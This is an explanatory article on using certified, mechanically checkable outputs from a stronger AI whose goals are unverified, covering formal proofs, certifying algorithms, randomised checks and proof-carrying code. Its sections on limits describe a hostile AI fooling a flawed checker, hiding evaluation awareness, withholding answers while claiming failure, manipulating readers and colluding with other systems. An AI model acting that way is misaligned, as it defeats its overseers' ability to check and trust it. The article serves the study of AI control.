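# Relying only on certified outputs from a stronger AI instead of verifying its goals

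## The strategy and the ideas it rests on

Relying only on certified outputs is a proposed way to use an AI system more capable than the people who run it, without first verifying its goals. People accept an output only if it comes with evidence that a simple, already trusted program can check, and they disregard everything else, including the system's assurances about itself. The standard example is a mathematical proof written in a form that a computer can verify line by line. A program that comes with a proof of its own correctness also qualifies. A forecast qualifies more loosely, because later events can confirm or refute it.

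The proposal responds to a problem that training creates. Developers do not write an AI system's goals into it. They run an algorithm that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes language models as "grown, not built". Good behaviour in tests does not reveal a system's goals, because a system with bad goals and some grasp of its situation has good reason to behave well while people are watching. There is some evidence that models notice when they are being tested. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to rebuild the activity from the words alone. During Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release,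 this method found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The training rewarded accurate rebuilding and did not explicitly reward faithful description, so the text is a useful lead but not a transcript of the model's thoughts.

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, might one day reveal an AI's goals, but as of December 2026 it offers no complete account. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team long aimed to understand the mechanisms fully but has moved over the past year towards work that can help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which leaves less for people to monitor. At Google DeepMind, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) had already reported a similar turn away from ambitious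 reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Cammarata takes a more optimistic view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), arguing that researchers misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Based on preliminary audits of one open model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of its neurons' responses have one main job. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center disagrees. He thinks researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the top models, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, knowing what each one responds to would still leave researchers far from knowing what the whole system would do if it had the chance.

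So the strategy sets the question of motives aside. People judge the output and ignore its author.

### A number and its factors

Finding two smaller whole numbers whose product is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 takes more than 193 million divisions if one tries every divisor from 2 upwards. If an AI system proposes 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287, anyone can check the answer by multiplying them by hand. If the product matches, the answer is equally good whether it came from a mathematician, a lucky guesser or a machine that wishes the questioner harm.

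In this example, the AI system is the *producer*, the powerful and untrusted system that supplies an output and the evidence for it. The multiplication is the *checker*, the simpler and trusted program or procedure that accepts or rejects what the producer supplies. The evidence is the *certificate*, which lets the checker confirm a stated property without trusting the producer. Here the two factors are both the answer and the certificate, but more often the certificate is a separate object, and it can be far longer than the answer.

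The certificate establishes a *formal statement*, an exact claim in a language that a machine can process. Here the claim is that *a* and *b* are whole numbers greater than 1 and that *a* × *b* equals the given number. Without the phrase "greater than 1", the producer could reply with 1 and the original number, and the checker would have to accept. The statement does not require the factors to be prime. Both are prime in this case, but the multiplication does not show that, so a person who wanted prime factors would need to add that requirement to the statement.

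The checker must also have *soundness*, the property that it never accepts a false claim. This is easy to lose. Many programs store whole numbers in 64 binary digits, which is too few for the number above, and on overflow they keep only the remainder after division by 2^64. A careless checker built that way would store the target as 18,446,744,073,709,551,615. It would then happily accept 3 and 6,148,914,691,236,517,205 as factors, since their product is exactly that smaller number, although 3 does not divide the original at all. A producer that had noticed the flaw would have no need to factor anything. (The opposite fault, a checker that turns away some correct answers, wastes work but lets no falsehood through.)

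The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for a certificate to mean what it appears to mean. It includes the checker, the compiler that turned the checker's source code into machine instructions, the hardware, and the definitions and assumptions behind the formal statement. In the multiplication example, the trusted base is very small for someone who works on paper, while someone who runs a program also relies on a processor and on having copied 21 digits correctly.

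The multiplication check does not depend on factoring being hard. If factoring became easy tomorrow, the check would work just as well, though people would have less need of a powerful producer. RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, is secure only while outsiders cannot factor certain very large numbers, and its future is in some doubt. On 3 December 2026, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reported joint statements from US agencies and from eight technology companies about recent cryptographic advances. The signatories urge a rapid move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers, though the details of the advances were not yet clear. Correct factors can also do damage. If the number belongs to somebody's encryption key, an attacker can use the certified factors to break the encryption.

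### From factors to proofs

Few answers can be checked as easily as by multiplying numbers. Formal proof provides the same kind of check for any claim that people can state exactly, if somebody can find a proof.

A formal proof is a finite list of lines in a fixed symbolic language. Each line must be an axiom, an assumption of the theorem, or the result of applying one of a few permitted rules to earlier lines. One such rule allows the line "Q" once the lines "P" and "if P then Q" have appeared. The checker tests each line by comparing patterns of symbols, which requires neither understanding the subject nor trusting the author. It accepts the proof if every line passes and the last line is the formal statement of the theorem.

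Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) describes verification as a search problem. A proof is a string of symbols, so the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, while recognising a correct one is trivial. With an alphabet of just two symbols, there are 2^40 strings of length 40, about a trillion. If the theorem splits into two halves that can be proved separately in 20 symbols each, the search shrinks to 2^20 + 2^20 strings, about two million, which is why good provers break problems up. The checker doesn't have to search. The paper's example is MetaMath, whose verifier takes 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. It can check any proof from the standard axioms of set theory, which are enough to encode mainstream mathematics. A competent programmer could read the verifier's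 code in an afternoon, but nobody could inspect the network that found the proof so easily.

Most people who work on formal proofs use a larger program called a *proof assistant*, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle. People or AI systems write proofs in it, and the software checks them mechanically. A proof assistant contains a lot of code for searching, filling in routine steps and displaying results, and some of that code will have bugs. Most of these bugs are harmless because every finished proof goes through the *kernel*, a small core that rechecks it from the beginning. A bug in the search code can make the software miss a proof, but only a bug in the kernel or another part of the trusted base can make it accept a false theorem.

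*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) contrasts computer algebra systems with proof assistants. A computer algebra system, which physicists use for integrals and equations, computes the answer to a specific question, and its users mostly take that answer on trust. A proof assistant shows that a mathematical object or a piece of software has some property. Sarma and Hay want engineers to combine the two so that answers come with certificates, and they see this as practical AI safety work that people could already do in 2017.

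The stakes of the method are most obvious in software. There, the formal statement is a *specification*, a description of what a program must do or must never do, and the certificate is a proof that the program complies. A program that comes with such a proof is called proof-carrying code, an idea that Tegmark and Omohundro trace to George Necula's 1998 thesis.

### The case for ignoring the author

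Tegmark and Omohundro make the most confident case for the strategy. They write, "Regardless of how intelligent a system becomes, it cannot prove a mathematical falsehood", and conclude that people can check proofs "independent of the alignment status of the AGIs which generated them". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that roughly matches or exceeds human ability in all areas; alignment is the match between its goals and people's.) On this view, a system that nobody trusts can still do an unlimited amount of design work and programming, as long as people require it to supply a proof with each design.

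Tegmark and Omohundro divide the making of a verified program into four jobs: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. People write the specification, with AI helping them notice properties they have left out, and AI can do the other three jobs. They give the AI that produces the code and proofs no part in writing the program that checks the proofs.

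The paper also makes the much larger claim that proof is the only way to control such systems. Tegmark and Omohundro start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They argue that, because computers have finitely many states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable hostile system may well find that way. They conclude that dangerous equipment, from DNA synthesis machines to the chips that run AI, should be built to run only when given a proof of safety. Researchers have since pursued related ideas under the name "guaranteed safe AI".

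The step from logic to machines is open to doubt. The theorem concerns a formal description of a system, which doesn't cover an attacker who heats a chip or bribes a technician. A proof may also exist but be too long for anyone to find. But the strategy of accepting only certified outputs relies only on the fact that a valid proof stays valid whoever wrote it, which seems hard to dispute. The weak point is checking that a proof is valid. No intelligence can prove a falsehood in a consistent logic, but it might very well get one past a particular program on a particular computer, as the 64-bit checker shows.

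### Earlier ways of using a system nobody trusts

The idea of getting useful work from a dangerous AI without fixing its goals predates this argument. One version is the "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. Sarma and Hay report that some researchers saw it as a way to avoid the immediate need to give AI the right values. They also quote the standard reply, from Armstrong, Bostrom and Sandberg, that an oracle can manipulate the person who reads its answers. Proposed remedies include resetting the system after every question and allowing it to answer only yes or no. The later "provability oracle" combines a restriction of that kind with a checker, so that people learn only whether a proof passed. Sarma and Hay also warn that a system could favour answers that are difficult to verify and use them to carry out a plan the user never notices. Requiring a certificate rules out those answers,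 though the system can still choose among the ones that pass.

Eric Drexler has pursued the same hope for decades, mostly by other means. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (MDL stands for minimum description length), Drexler (2015) assumes that the systems are opaque, that economic pressure will put them to use regardless and that no full solution is ready. He proposes controlling what a system knows. A capable AI first produces the most compact program that can still learn well. Compression should remove vocabulary, history and plans about the outside world, which take up space without helping the program learn. Developers then teach each copy of this program one narrow subject and restart it from a saved state so that it remembers nothing between tasks. Drexler has in mind specialists such as a superhuman theorem prover with no knowledge of language or politics.

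The AI that does the compressing might hide something in its output. Drexler answers that developers can go back to an early version that is not yet scheming against anyone and start from there. That may be right, but it relies on a mild assumption about the AI's motives, which proof checking does not require. Drexler also grants that these techniques cannot ensure safety by themselves, since people could combine harmless specialists into a dangerous system.

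A second proposal sets untrusted systems against one another. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025) describes an arrangement in which some AI systems compete to propose plans, others compete to find fault with them, and people choose among them. Specialised agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps while other systems monitor budgets and milestones. The usual objection is that the AI systems will collude. Drexler replies that collusion is fragile under conditions that engineers can arrange: many participants with different histories and opposed objectives, few communication channels between them, one-off decisions, and a setup in which one defector can expose the rest.

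This covers far more than proof does, because a critic can attack a budget or a political plan that nobody could write as a formal statement. But it replaces a 300-line checker, which has no objectives and so cannot collude, with a critic that is itself powerful and untrusted. The critic's verdict is an argument that people have to assess. The guarantee also weakens as the systems become more alike, and systems trained by similar methods on much the same text may be very alike.

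### What a certificate leaves open

Suppose, then, that the checker for factors works perfectly and that the producer has bad goals. It can still do quite a lot.

Checking an answer leaves four risks. If the producer proposed the task, or persuaded someone else to, a correct answer may serve the producer's own goals. The formal statement may not match what people meant, as when they want prime factors but ask only for factors. The producer may be able to fool the checker, and it will look harder for overflow errors than any honest user would. Finally, many tasks have more than one *valid output*, meaning an output the checker would accept. For example, 30 can be factored as 2 × 15, 3 × 10 or 5 × 6, and the producer decides which of these people see.

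A checker that examines only the outputs it receives cannot detect what the AI withholds. An AI asked to factor a number, for example, could find the factors and report that it failed. Some results also need explaining. Two long numbers hardly do, but a proof of a million lines does, and if the AI writes the summary, people are reading uncertified text from the system they had decided not to trust. The strategy also leaves open what people should do where no certificate exists, as with a medical plan or advice about a war, which is the work they most want from a system cleverer than themselves.

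## Choosing tasks whose answers can be checked

Whether an answer can be certified often depends on what the answer is. Suppose a hospital asks an AI system for a rota for 40 nurses that obeys two pages of rules about rest, skills and holidays. If such a rota exists, the system can supply it, and a short program can check it against each rule. If none exists, the system has nothing comparable to supply. It can report that the task is impossible, but it could report the same thing if it had not tried, or if its goal was to get the hospital to drop a rule.

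### Yes answers and no answers

Complexity theory, a branch of computer science that studies how much work problems take, defines this difference precisely. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class *NP* if it has a checking program that runs in polynomial time and accepts at least one certificate when the right answer is yes, but none when the right answer is no. Polynomial time means that the number of steps for a question of size *n* is at most some fixed power of *n*, so the program can read only a fairly short certificate. The definition puts no limit on the certificate's author, who may have unlimited computing power and may be trying to deceive the checker.

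*117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) gives schedules, routes and proofs as examples of things that are hard to find but quick to check. Proofs qualify only if their length is limited, because whether a theorem has a proof of at most a million lines is a question in NP, while whether it has any proof at all sets no bound on how long the certificate might be.

Nobody has published a proof that finding is ever harder than checking in this sense. This open question is the P versus NP problem, where P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time without a certificate. Most researchers expect the two classes to differ, and AI systems are getting closer to the question. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of an algebraic analogue. Researchers had regarded this analogue as a warm-up since the late 1970s, according to Aaronson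 (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, warn that a solution to P versus NP would endanger bank transactions and nuclear secrets, but the danger would come from a fast method for solving NP problems, not from a proof that no such method exists.

The class *coNP* contains the problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. The general rota problem is in NP, and most researchers doubt that it is also in coNP, but this too is unproven. If P equalled NP, every problem in NP would have a fast solver, and running it would confirm a "no" as easily as a "yes". A proof that NP and coNP differ would therefore also prove that P and NP differ.

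Some problems are in both classes. One is deciding whether a number has a divisor in a given range. The 21-digit number from the factoring example has no divisor between 2 and 100 million. Its two factors certify this once a program has confirmed that both are prime, which takes little time. Any divisor greater than 1 must be one of those primes or the number itself, and all three are above 100 million.

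These classes also describe the worst case. A particular rota may be impossible for a reason that fits on one line, such as Tuesday night needing three anaesthetic nurses when the hospital employs two. But no known method guarantees a short proof for every impossible rota.

### Programs that justify their answers

Users of ordinary software face a milder form of this problem, because they cannot tell whether a bug has made a program's answer wrong. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) argues that for complex tasks people should accept only algorithms that return a certificate with every answer. A valid certificate must prove that the answer is right for the given input, checking it must be trivial, and the user must be able to understand easily why it proves the answer.

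Their introductory example is testing whether a graph is *bipartite*. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and it is bipartite if its points can be coloured with two colours so that every line joins points of different colours. Suppose Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dan and Eve must form two teams, and five pairs refuse to work together: Ana and Ben, Ana and Cleo, Ben and Dan, Cleo and Eve, Dan and Eve. The people are the points, the pairs who refuse to work together are the lines, and the teams are the colours. The algorithm runs as follows.

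1. It colours Ana red.
2. Ana's quarrels force Ben and Cleo to be green. The algorithm records that both got their colour from Ana.
3. Ben's quarrel with Dan makes Dan red, and Cleo's quarrel with Eve makes Eve red. The algorithm records these sources too.
4. It looks at every quarrel and finds that Dan and Eve are both red.
5. It follows the records back from Dan to Ben to Ana, and from Eve to Cleo to Ana. Together with the quarrel between Dan and Eve, these make a loop of five lines: Ana, Ben, Dan, Eve, Cleo and back to Ana.

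That loop is the certificate for "no". Colours must alternate along it, so returning to Ana after an odd number of steps would require her to have the opposite of her own colour. The checker confirms that the five quarrels are on the original list, that they form a loop, and that five is odd. If Dan and Eve made up, the algorithm would instead return the colouring, with Ana, Dan and Eve in one team and Ben and Cleo in the other, and the checker would check the four remaining quarrels against it.

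A theorem guarantees that every graph that is not bipartite contains an odd loop, so an honest producer always has something to show. The user doesn't need to know the theorem, because the protection against a dishonest producer comes entirely from the simple argument about alternating colours.

Mehlhorn and his colleague Stefan Näher learned the value of checkable answers from a bug in LEDA, their library of algorithms. Version 2.0 had a test for whether a graph could be drawn on paper without lines crossing, and it wrongly reported that some graphs could not. The algorithm was correct but the code was not, and users had believed its answers. From version 2.1 the test supplied certificates, which made it much slower at first. McConnell and colleagues report another wrong answer, from version 4.2 of Mathematica, which answered 2 when asked for the smallest *x* that equals both 1 and 2, although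 no such *x* exists.

A certificate can also depend on an assumption about the input. To show that a number is missing from a sorted list, a program can point to two neighbouring entries, one smaller than the number and one larger. But if the list is 3, 8, 5, 12, the neighbours 3 and 8 would wrongly certify that 5 is missing. The check is sound only if someone has confirmed that the list is sorted, and a producer that supplies both the list and the certificate could exploit this by supplying an unsorted list.

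Optimisation seems harder, since "no better plan exists" is a claim about every plan at once. Yet linear programming, which maximises a total subject to limits on weighted sums, has a neat certificate for it. Say a workshop earns £3 for a chair and £2 for a stool. Each takes an hour, there are 4 hours, and there are parts for only 3 chairs. The producer proposes 3 chairs and 1 stool, for £11. To show that nothing beats this, it supplies a multiplier for each limit, here 2 and 1:

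2 × (chairs + stools ≤ 4) + 1 × (chairs ≤ 3) gives 3 × chairs + 2 × stools ≤ 11.

The left side is the workshop's income, so every permitted plan earns at most £11. Such multipliers always exist when a best plan exists and fractions are allowed. But a rota must use whole nurses, so the best bound of this kind may not match the value of the best plan, and then it can't serve as a short certificate that the plan is optimal.

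McConnell and colleagues also prove that every deterministic program can supply certificates with no serious loss of speed, provided that there is a formal proof that the program is correct. The certificate consists of the program's text and that proof, and the checker must run the program again. This would not help people who turned to a powerful AI system because they could not do the computation themselves.

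### A certificate of 200 terabytes

When a "no" answer has no short certificate, a long one may still be enough. The best-known example concerns Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, that satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*². Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether all the positive whole numbers can be sorted into two groups so that neither contains a complete triple. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that they cannot. Such a split is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but becomes impossible once 7,825 is included.

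A computer can check the split for 7,824 in a second. For 7,825 the certificate took up almost 200 terabytes.

Heule and colleagues gave each number a true-or-false variable that records its group. For every triple, they required at least one of the three numbers to be in the first group and at least one to be in the second. A 19-line program produces these conditions, so people can read it to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem. The team then divided the problem into a million cases and ran them on 800 processor cores for about two days, using a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions.

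In every successful split of the first 7,824 numbers, 5,180 and 5,865 are in one group, while 625 and 7,800 are in the other. Since 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², adding 7,825 to either group completes a triple, so no split can be extended to include it. The enormous part of the proof is showing that every successful split has this form.

The certificate is a *proof of unsatisfiability*, a sequence of steps that add conditions to the list or delete them. Each addition must follow a rule that keeps a satisfiable list satisfiable. The last step adds an empty condition, which nothing can satisfy, so the original list had no solution. The proof took up 14 terabytes even when compressed, so the team published a 68-gigabyte description of the cases from which anyone can regenerate it. Solving the problem took about 35,000 processor hours and checking the proof took about 16,000.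 Checking therefore took nearly half as much work as solving, a much larger share than when factors are checked by multiplying them.

Heule and colleagues call such proofs "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view. This doesn't impair certification, because checking a proof requires no insight.

The checker used in 2016 had to search for the justification of each step. Tools now commonly write proofs in a format called LRAT, which lists the earlier conditions that justify each new one, so the checker only has to follow the list. Such a checker is simple enough that people can prove it correct in a proof assistant, and they have done so for several.

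### Random tests

Some answers need no certificate because the checker can test them itself with little computation. *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) develops a theory of such checking for ordinary programs. The checker receives a question and a program's answer, and it may run the program on other questions. With high probability, it accepts if the program is right on all questions and rejects if the given answer is wrong. If the given answer is right but the program is wrong on some other question, the checker may accept or reject.

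McConnell and colleagues object that this theory allows any checker that runs in polynomial time, however complicated, and assumes that the checker is correct. The theory is also hard to apply to an untrusted AI system, because it treats the program as a fixed function whose answer to one question cannot depend on earlier questions. An AI system that remembers the conversation could adapt, so people would have to restart it from a saved state before each question.

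Random choices make such tests hard to cheat. Casting out nines, a check on multiplication, has no random choices. It replaces each number by its remainder after division by 9. For 12 × 13, the remainders are 3 and 4. Their product is 12, which leaves remainder 3, so the correct answer must also leave remainder 3. The false answer 165 does too, so it passes. The test catches most accidental errors, but a hostile producer can evade it by making its error a multiple of 9. The checker can make this much harder by waiting for the answer and then picking the divisor at random from a large set of primes, since any given error is a multiple of only a few of them.

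In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds used randomness to check the product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers. Let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose a producer returns *C*, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The checker picks a column *x* of random zeros and ones, computes *Bx*, multiplies the result by *A*, and compares that with *Cx*. For *x* = (1, 1), *Bx* is (11, 15) and *A*(*Bx*) is (41, 93), but *Cx* is (41, 94), so the checker rejects *C*. The checker would also catch the error with *x* = (0, 1), but not with (1, 0) or (0, 0).

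For matrices of any size, a trial with a random vector *x* of 0s and 1s misses an error with probability at most 1/2. If *C* is wrong, *AB* − *C* has a nonzero entry *d* in some row. Once all the entries of *x* are fixed except the one that *d* multiplies, changing that entry from 0 to 1 changes the row's total by *d*, so at most one of the two values can give zero and hide the error. Forty independent trials all miss with probability at most 1/2^40, about one in a trillion.

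A trial multiplies a matrix by a column three times, which takes 3*n*² multiplications of numbers. For *n* = 10,000, that is 300 million per trial and 12 billion for 40 trials. Recomputing the matrix product by the schoolbook method takes *n*³ multiplications, or a trillion.

In theory, the product can be recomputed faster. OpenAI proved in November 2026 that the best possible methods need about *n*^2.25 operations as *n* grows, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) had already given a method that reaches this rate. According to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026), the result also shows that, for every *n*, any method needs at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, which is 500 million for *n* = 10,000. Forty trials take more than that, but the checker can instead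 draw the entries of *x* from a trillion possible values. Once the other entries are fixed, at most one of those values can hide the error. A single trial then gives the same assurance as forty with 300 million multiplications, though of larger numbers, and no method of recomputing the product could use so few.

This depends on the producer not knowing *x* in advance. A producer that could predict the column (1, 0) would put its errors in the second column of *C*, which that test doesn't check. The source of random numbers is therefore part of the trusted base.

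### Questions that take a conversation

Randomness also helps in checking "no" answers, if the checker can question the producer. In an *interactive proof*, the two exchange messages, and the checker chooses its questions at random. The central technique restates the claim that a problem has no solution as a claim about a sum.

Take the formula "*p* is true and *q* is false". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression *p*(1 − *q*) equals 1 for the only assignment that satisfies the formula and 0 for the other three. Its sum over all four assignments is therefore the number of solutions, which is 1. Suppose the producer claims the sum is 0.

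The checker asks for the sum over *q* alone, as an expression in *p*. The true expression is *p*, whose values at *p* = 0 and *p* = 1 add up to 1. That would contradict the producer's claim, so the producer has to send something false, say the constant 0. The checker then picks a random whole number from 0 to 100 for *p*, say 7. The producer is now committed to the claim that 7(1 − *q*), added up over *q* = 0 and *q* = 1, gives 0, when it gives 7. When the checker asks for the expression in *q*, the producer must send another false line, say 0 again. The checker picks a random value for *q*, say 30, and calculates 7 × (1 − 30) = −203. This is not 0, so it rejects the claim. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so a false claim gets through only if one of the random numbers hits the point where the false line meets the true one, which happens less than 2 per cent of the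 time.

The checker could have tried all four assignments of two variables, but 300 variables have more assignments than there are atoms in the observable universe, and the checker still needs only 300 rounds. With more variables, the lines become curves, and the checker works with remainders modulo a large prime to keep the numbers manageable. In 1990 Adi Shamir extended this technique to all of *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains both NP and coNP, as well as perfect play in many board games. Interactive proofs don't work for problems outside PSPACE, so theorists write the result as IP = PSPACE.

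The checker has little work to do, but the producer may have far more, because it has to evaluate sums over astronomically many assignments, with variables set to values such as *p* = 7 that don't correspond to true or false. A system that noticed the shortage of anaesthetic nurses would know that the rota was impossible but might be unable to compute those sums. It would do better to write its reason as a formal proof. Interactive proofs therefore extend what people could verify in principle, but a system that can solve a problem may not be able to carry out the protocol.

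*Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) offers short certificates for every computation, without any back-and-forth between prover and verifier. The scheme requires either an idealised random function that both sides can consult or an unproved assumption about what is hard to compute. False certificates exist, and the scheme is sound only if they are too hard to find. It is reasonable to assume this of ordinary fraudsters, but less safe to assume it of a system whose abilities nobody has measured.

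### What a certificate would cover

In practice, a task is suitable if people can write, before the system starts work, a program that decides which outputs to accept. They can do this for "a rota that obeys these rules" but not for "a good rota". A small change to the request often helps. "The cheapest rota" may have no short certificate, but "a rota that costs at most £50,000 a week" has one. Questions where both a yes and a no can be certified, like the one about two teams, are better still, because the system cannot pass off a false no as true.

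Even a perfect check covers only the formal statement. Maier points out that the Lean check of the matrix exponent applies to methods that never divide, while the theorem in the paper allows division. As tasks get further from mathematics, the formal statement leaves out more of what people want to know, and eventually most of it.

| Task | What a certificate would establish | What it would leave out |
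|---|---|---|
| Proof | The formal statement follows from the stated axioms | Whether the statement means what people intended |
| Program | The code meets its specification on every permitted input | Anything the specification omits, such as secrets that leak through timing |
| Schedule | Every listed rule holds and, with further evidence, no cheaper schedule exists | Rules that nobody listed, and whether the staff turn up |
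| Chip layout | The layout matches the circuit design and obeys the factory's spacing rules | Flaws in the design itself, and faults or tampering in manufacture |
| Drug candidate | The molecule has a computed property, such as strong binding, in a stated model | Whether the model fits the human body, and what else the molecule does there |
| Forecast | Nothing on delivery; later, whether the event happened | Whether the next forecast deserves trust, and whether this one influenced the event |
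| Policy advice | At most, that the sums are right and the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions | Whether the assumptions are true and the aims are worth pursuing |

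## Accepting programs from an untrusted author

In the 1990s, computer scientists working on operating systems found a way to accept programs from authors they did not trust. The core of an operating system, called the kernel (unrelated to a proof assistant's kernel), can read and change everything on the machine. Some applications run much faster if the kernel runs part of their code inside itself, but bad code there can take over the whole computer. One defence is to check every step as the code runs, which is slow. Another is to accept only code with a trusted person's digital signature, but a signature shows only who vouched for the code, not whether it is safe.

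*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) proposed proof-carrying code instead. The system that will run the program, called the host, publishes a safety policy. The author ships the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The host works out for itself what the proof must establish, and a small checker decides whether it does. If so, the program runs at full speed with no further checks.

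### How the host decides

Suppose a kernel keeps two neighbouring 8-byte words for each application, a tag and a data word. The application may read both, but it may change the data word only if the tag is not 0. The kernel gives the program the tag's address, *a*, so the data word is at *a* + 8. The policy therefore guarantees that *a* and *a* + 8 are readable, and that *a* + 8 is writable if the tag is not 0.

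An application sends this program, which adds 1 to the data word when that is allowed:

1. Compute *b* = *a* + 8.
2. Read the data word at *a* + 8.
3. Read the tag at *b* − 8.
4. Add 1 to the copy of the data word.
5. If the tag is 0, stop.
6. Write the new value to *b*.

The host works backwards from the program's last instruction and notes what each memory access requires. Together, these requirements form one condition: *a* + 8 is readable, (*a* + 8) − 8 is readable, and if the tag at (*a* + 8) − 8 is not 0, then *a* + 8 is writable. The formal statement is that the policy's guarantees imply this condition.

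The proof depends on (*a* + 8) − 8 being equal to *a*. Arithmetic in a 64-bit processor wraps around, so the equation holds only if *a* is between 0 and 2^64 − 1, and the policy has to guarantee that too. The checker, about five pages of C code, took 1.4 milliseconds to check the proof.

If the author left out step 5, the condition would require *a* + 8 to be writable whatever the tag was. That doesn't follow from the policy, so no valid proof would exist. Nor can the author prove an easier claim instead. Necula explains in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) that both sides compute the condition, the author to prove it and the host to check that the proof is of the right claim. If somebody alters the program on its way to the host, the old proof will almost certainly not fit the new condition. If it does fit, the altered program is also safe.

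### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that check each packet of data arriving from a network and decide whether to pass it to an application. Their policy let a filter read only the packet and a small scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forwards, which ensured that it always finished. It also barred the filter from touching certain reserved registers. They wrote four filters by hand in machine instructions and measured them on a 175-megahertz computer.

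| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Program with proof (bytes) | Checking time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Internet packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| Internet packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| Internet and address-lookup packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| Packets of the TCP protocol for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as long as the code they described. The standard method at the time, which interpreted each filter and checked it as it ran, was about ten times slower per packet. After 1,200 packets, or a little over a second of traffic on the recorded network, the TCP filter had saved as much time as it took to check its proof.

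Finding the proofs was harder. A prover that Necula and Lee called a toy needed 5 to 10 seconds per filter, and sometimes a person had to add a fact about arithmetic. Programs with loops also need an *invariant*, a statement that is true on every pass through the loop, and Necula and Lee had to write those by hand.

### Removing 23,000 lines from the trusted base

The host had to trust more than the five-page checker. It also had to trust the program that computes the condition, because a bug there makes the host check a proof of the wrong claim. *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) reports that this program ran to 23,000 lines of C in one later system. Many systems also had built-in rules about types of data, such as what a program may assume about the memory behind a pointer, and people had checked those rules only on paper.

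Appel's foundational version removes both. It defines in logic what each machine instruction does. After an addition, for example, one register holds the sum of two others, and all other registers and memory are unchanged. A load instruction has a defined result only if the policy allows its address. A program is safe if every state it can reach has a defined next step. The author has to prove safety directly from these definitions, proving any rules about types as lemmas. Authors can therefore use reasoning the host's designers never thought of, and the host doesn't have to trust it.

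In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) reduced the trusted code to fewer than 2,700 lines, compared with 36,000 in an earlier proof-carrying system for Java programs and between 50,000 and 200,000 in ordinary Java systems. The specification made up 1,865 of their lines, and most of it described the Sparc processor. If that description is wrong, even a perfect checker will certify programs using proofs that may not hold on the real processor. People still have to trust the hardware, but they no longer have to trust anyone's skill at writing proofs.

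### What Linux and web browsers check

Linux solves a similar problem mostly without certificates. Its eBPF system lets people load small programs into the kernel for jobs such as network monitoring. A verifier inside the kernel first analyses each program to check that it uses memory safely and always finishes (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, *Keel*, 2026).

The verifier has to work out for itself why a program is safe, so it rejects some safe programs. For example, a program might write *n* bytes into an 800-byte buffer and then at most 800 − *n* more, so it can never write past the end. The verifier tracks the two amounts separately and records that each is between 0 and 800. It then adds the upper limits and rejects the program because it might reach byte 1,600. The verifier is also complicated, and according to *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024), nobody had yet made a comprehensive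 formal study of whether it is sound.

Researchers have therefore returned to proofs. In a system called BCF, the kernel outputs the condition it could not establish, a solver outside the kernel looks for a proof, and the kernel checks it. For the 800-byte buffer, the proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in BCF's checker, some of which let forged proofs through, and built a replacement that they proved correct in Lean. In *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF*, Fink (2026) proposes that certificates also supply loop invariants, so the kernel only has to confirm them.

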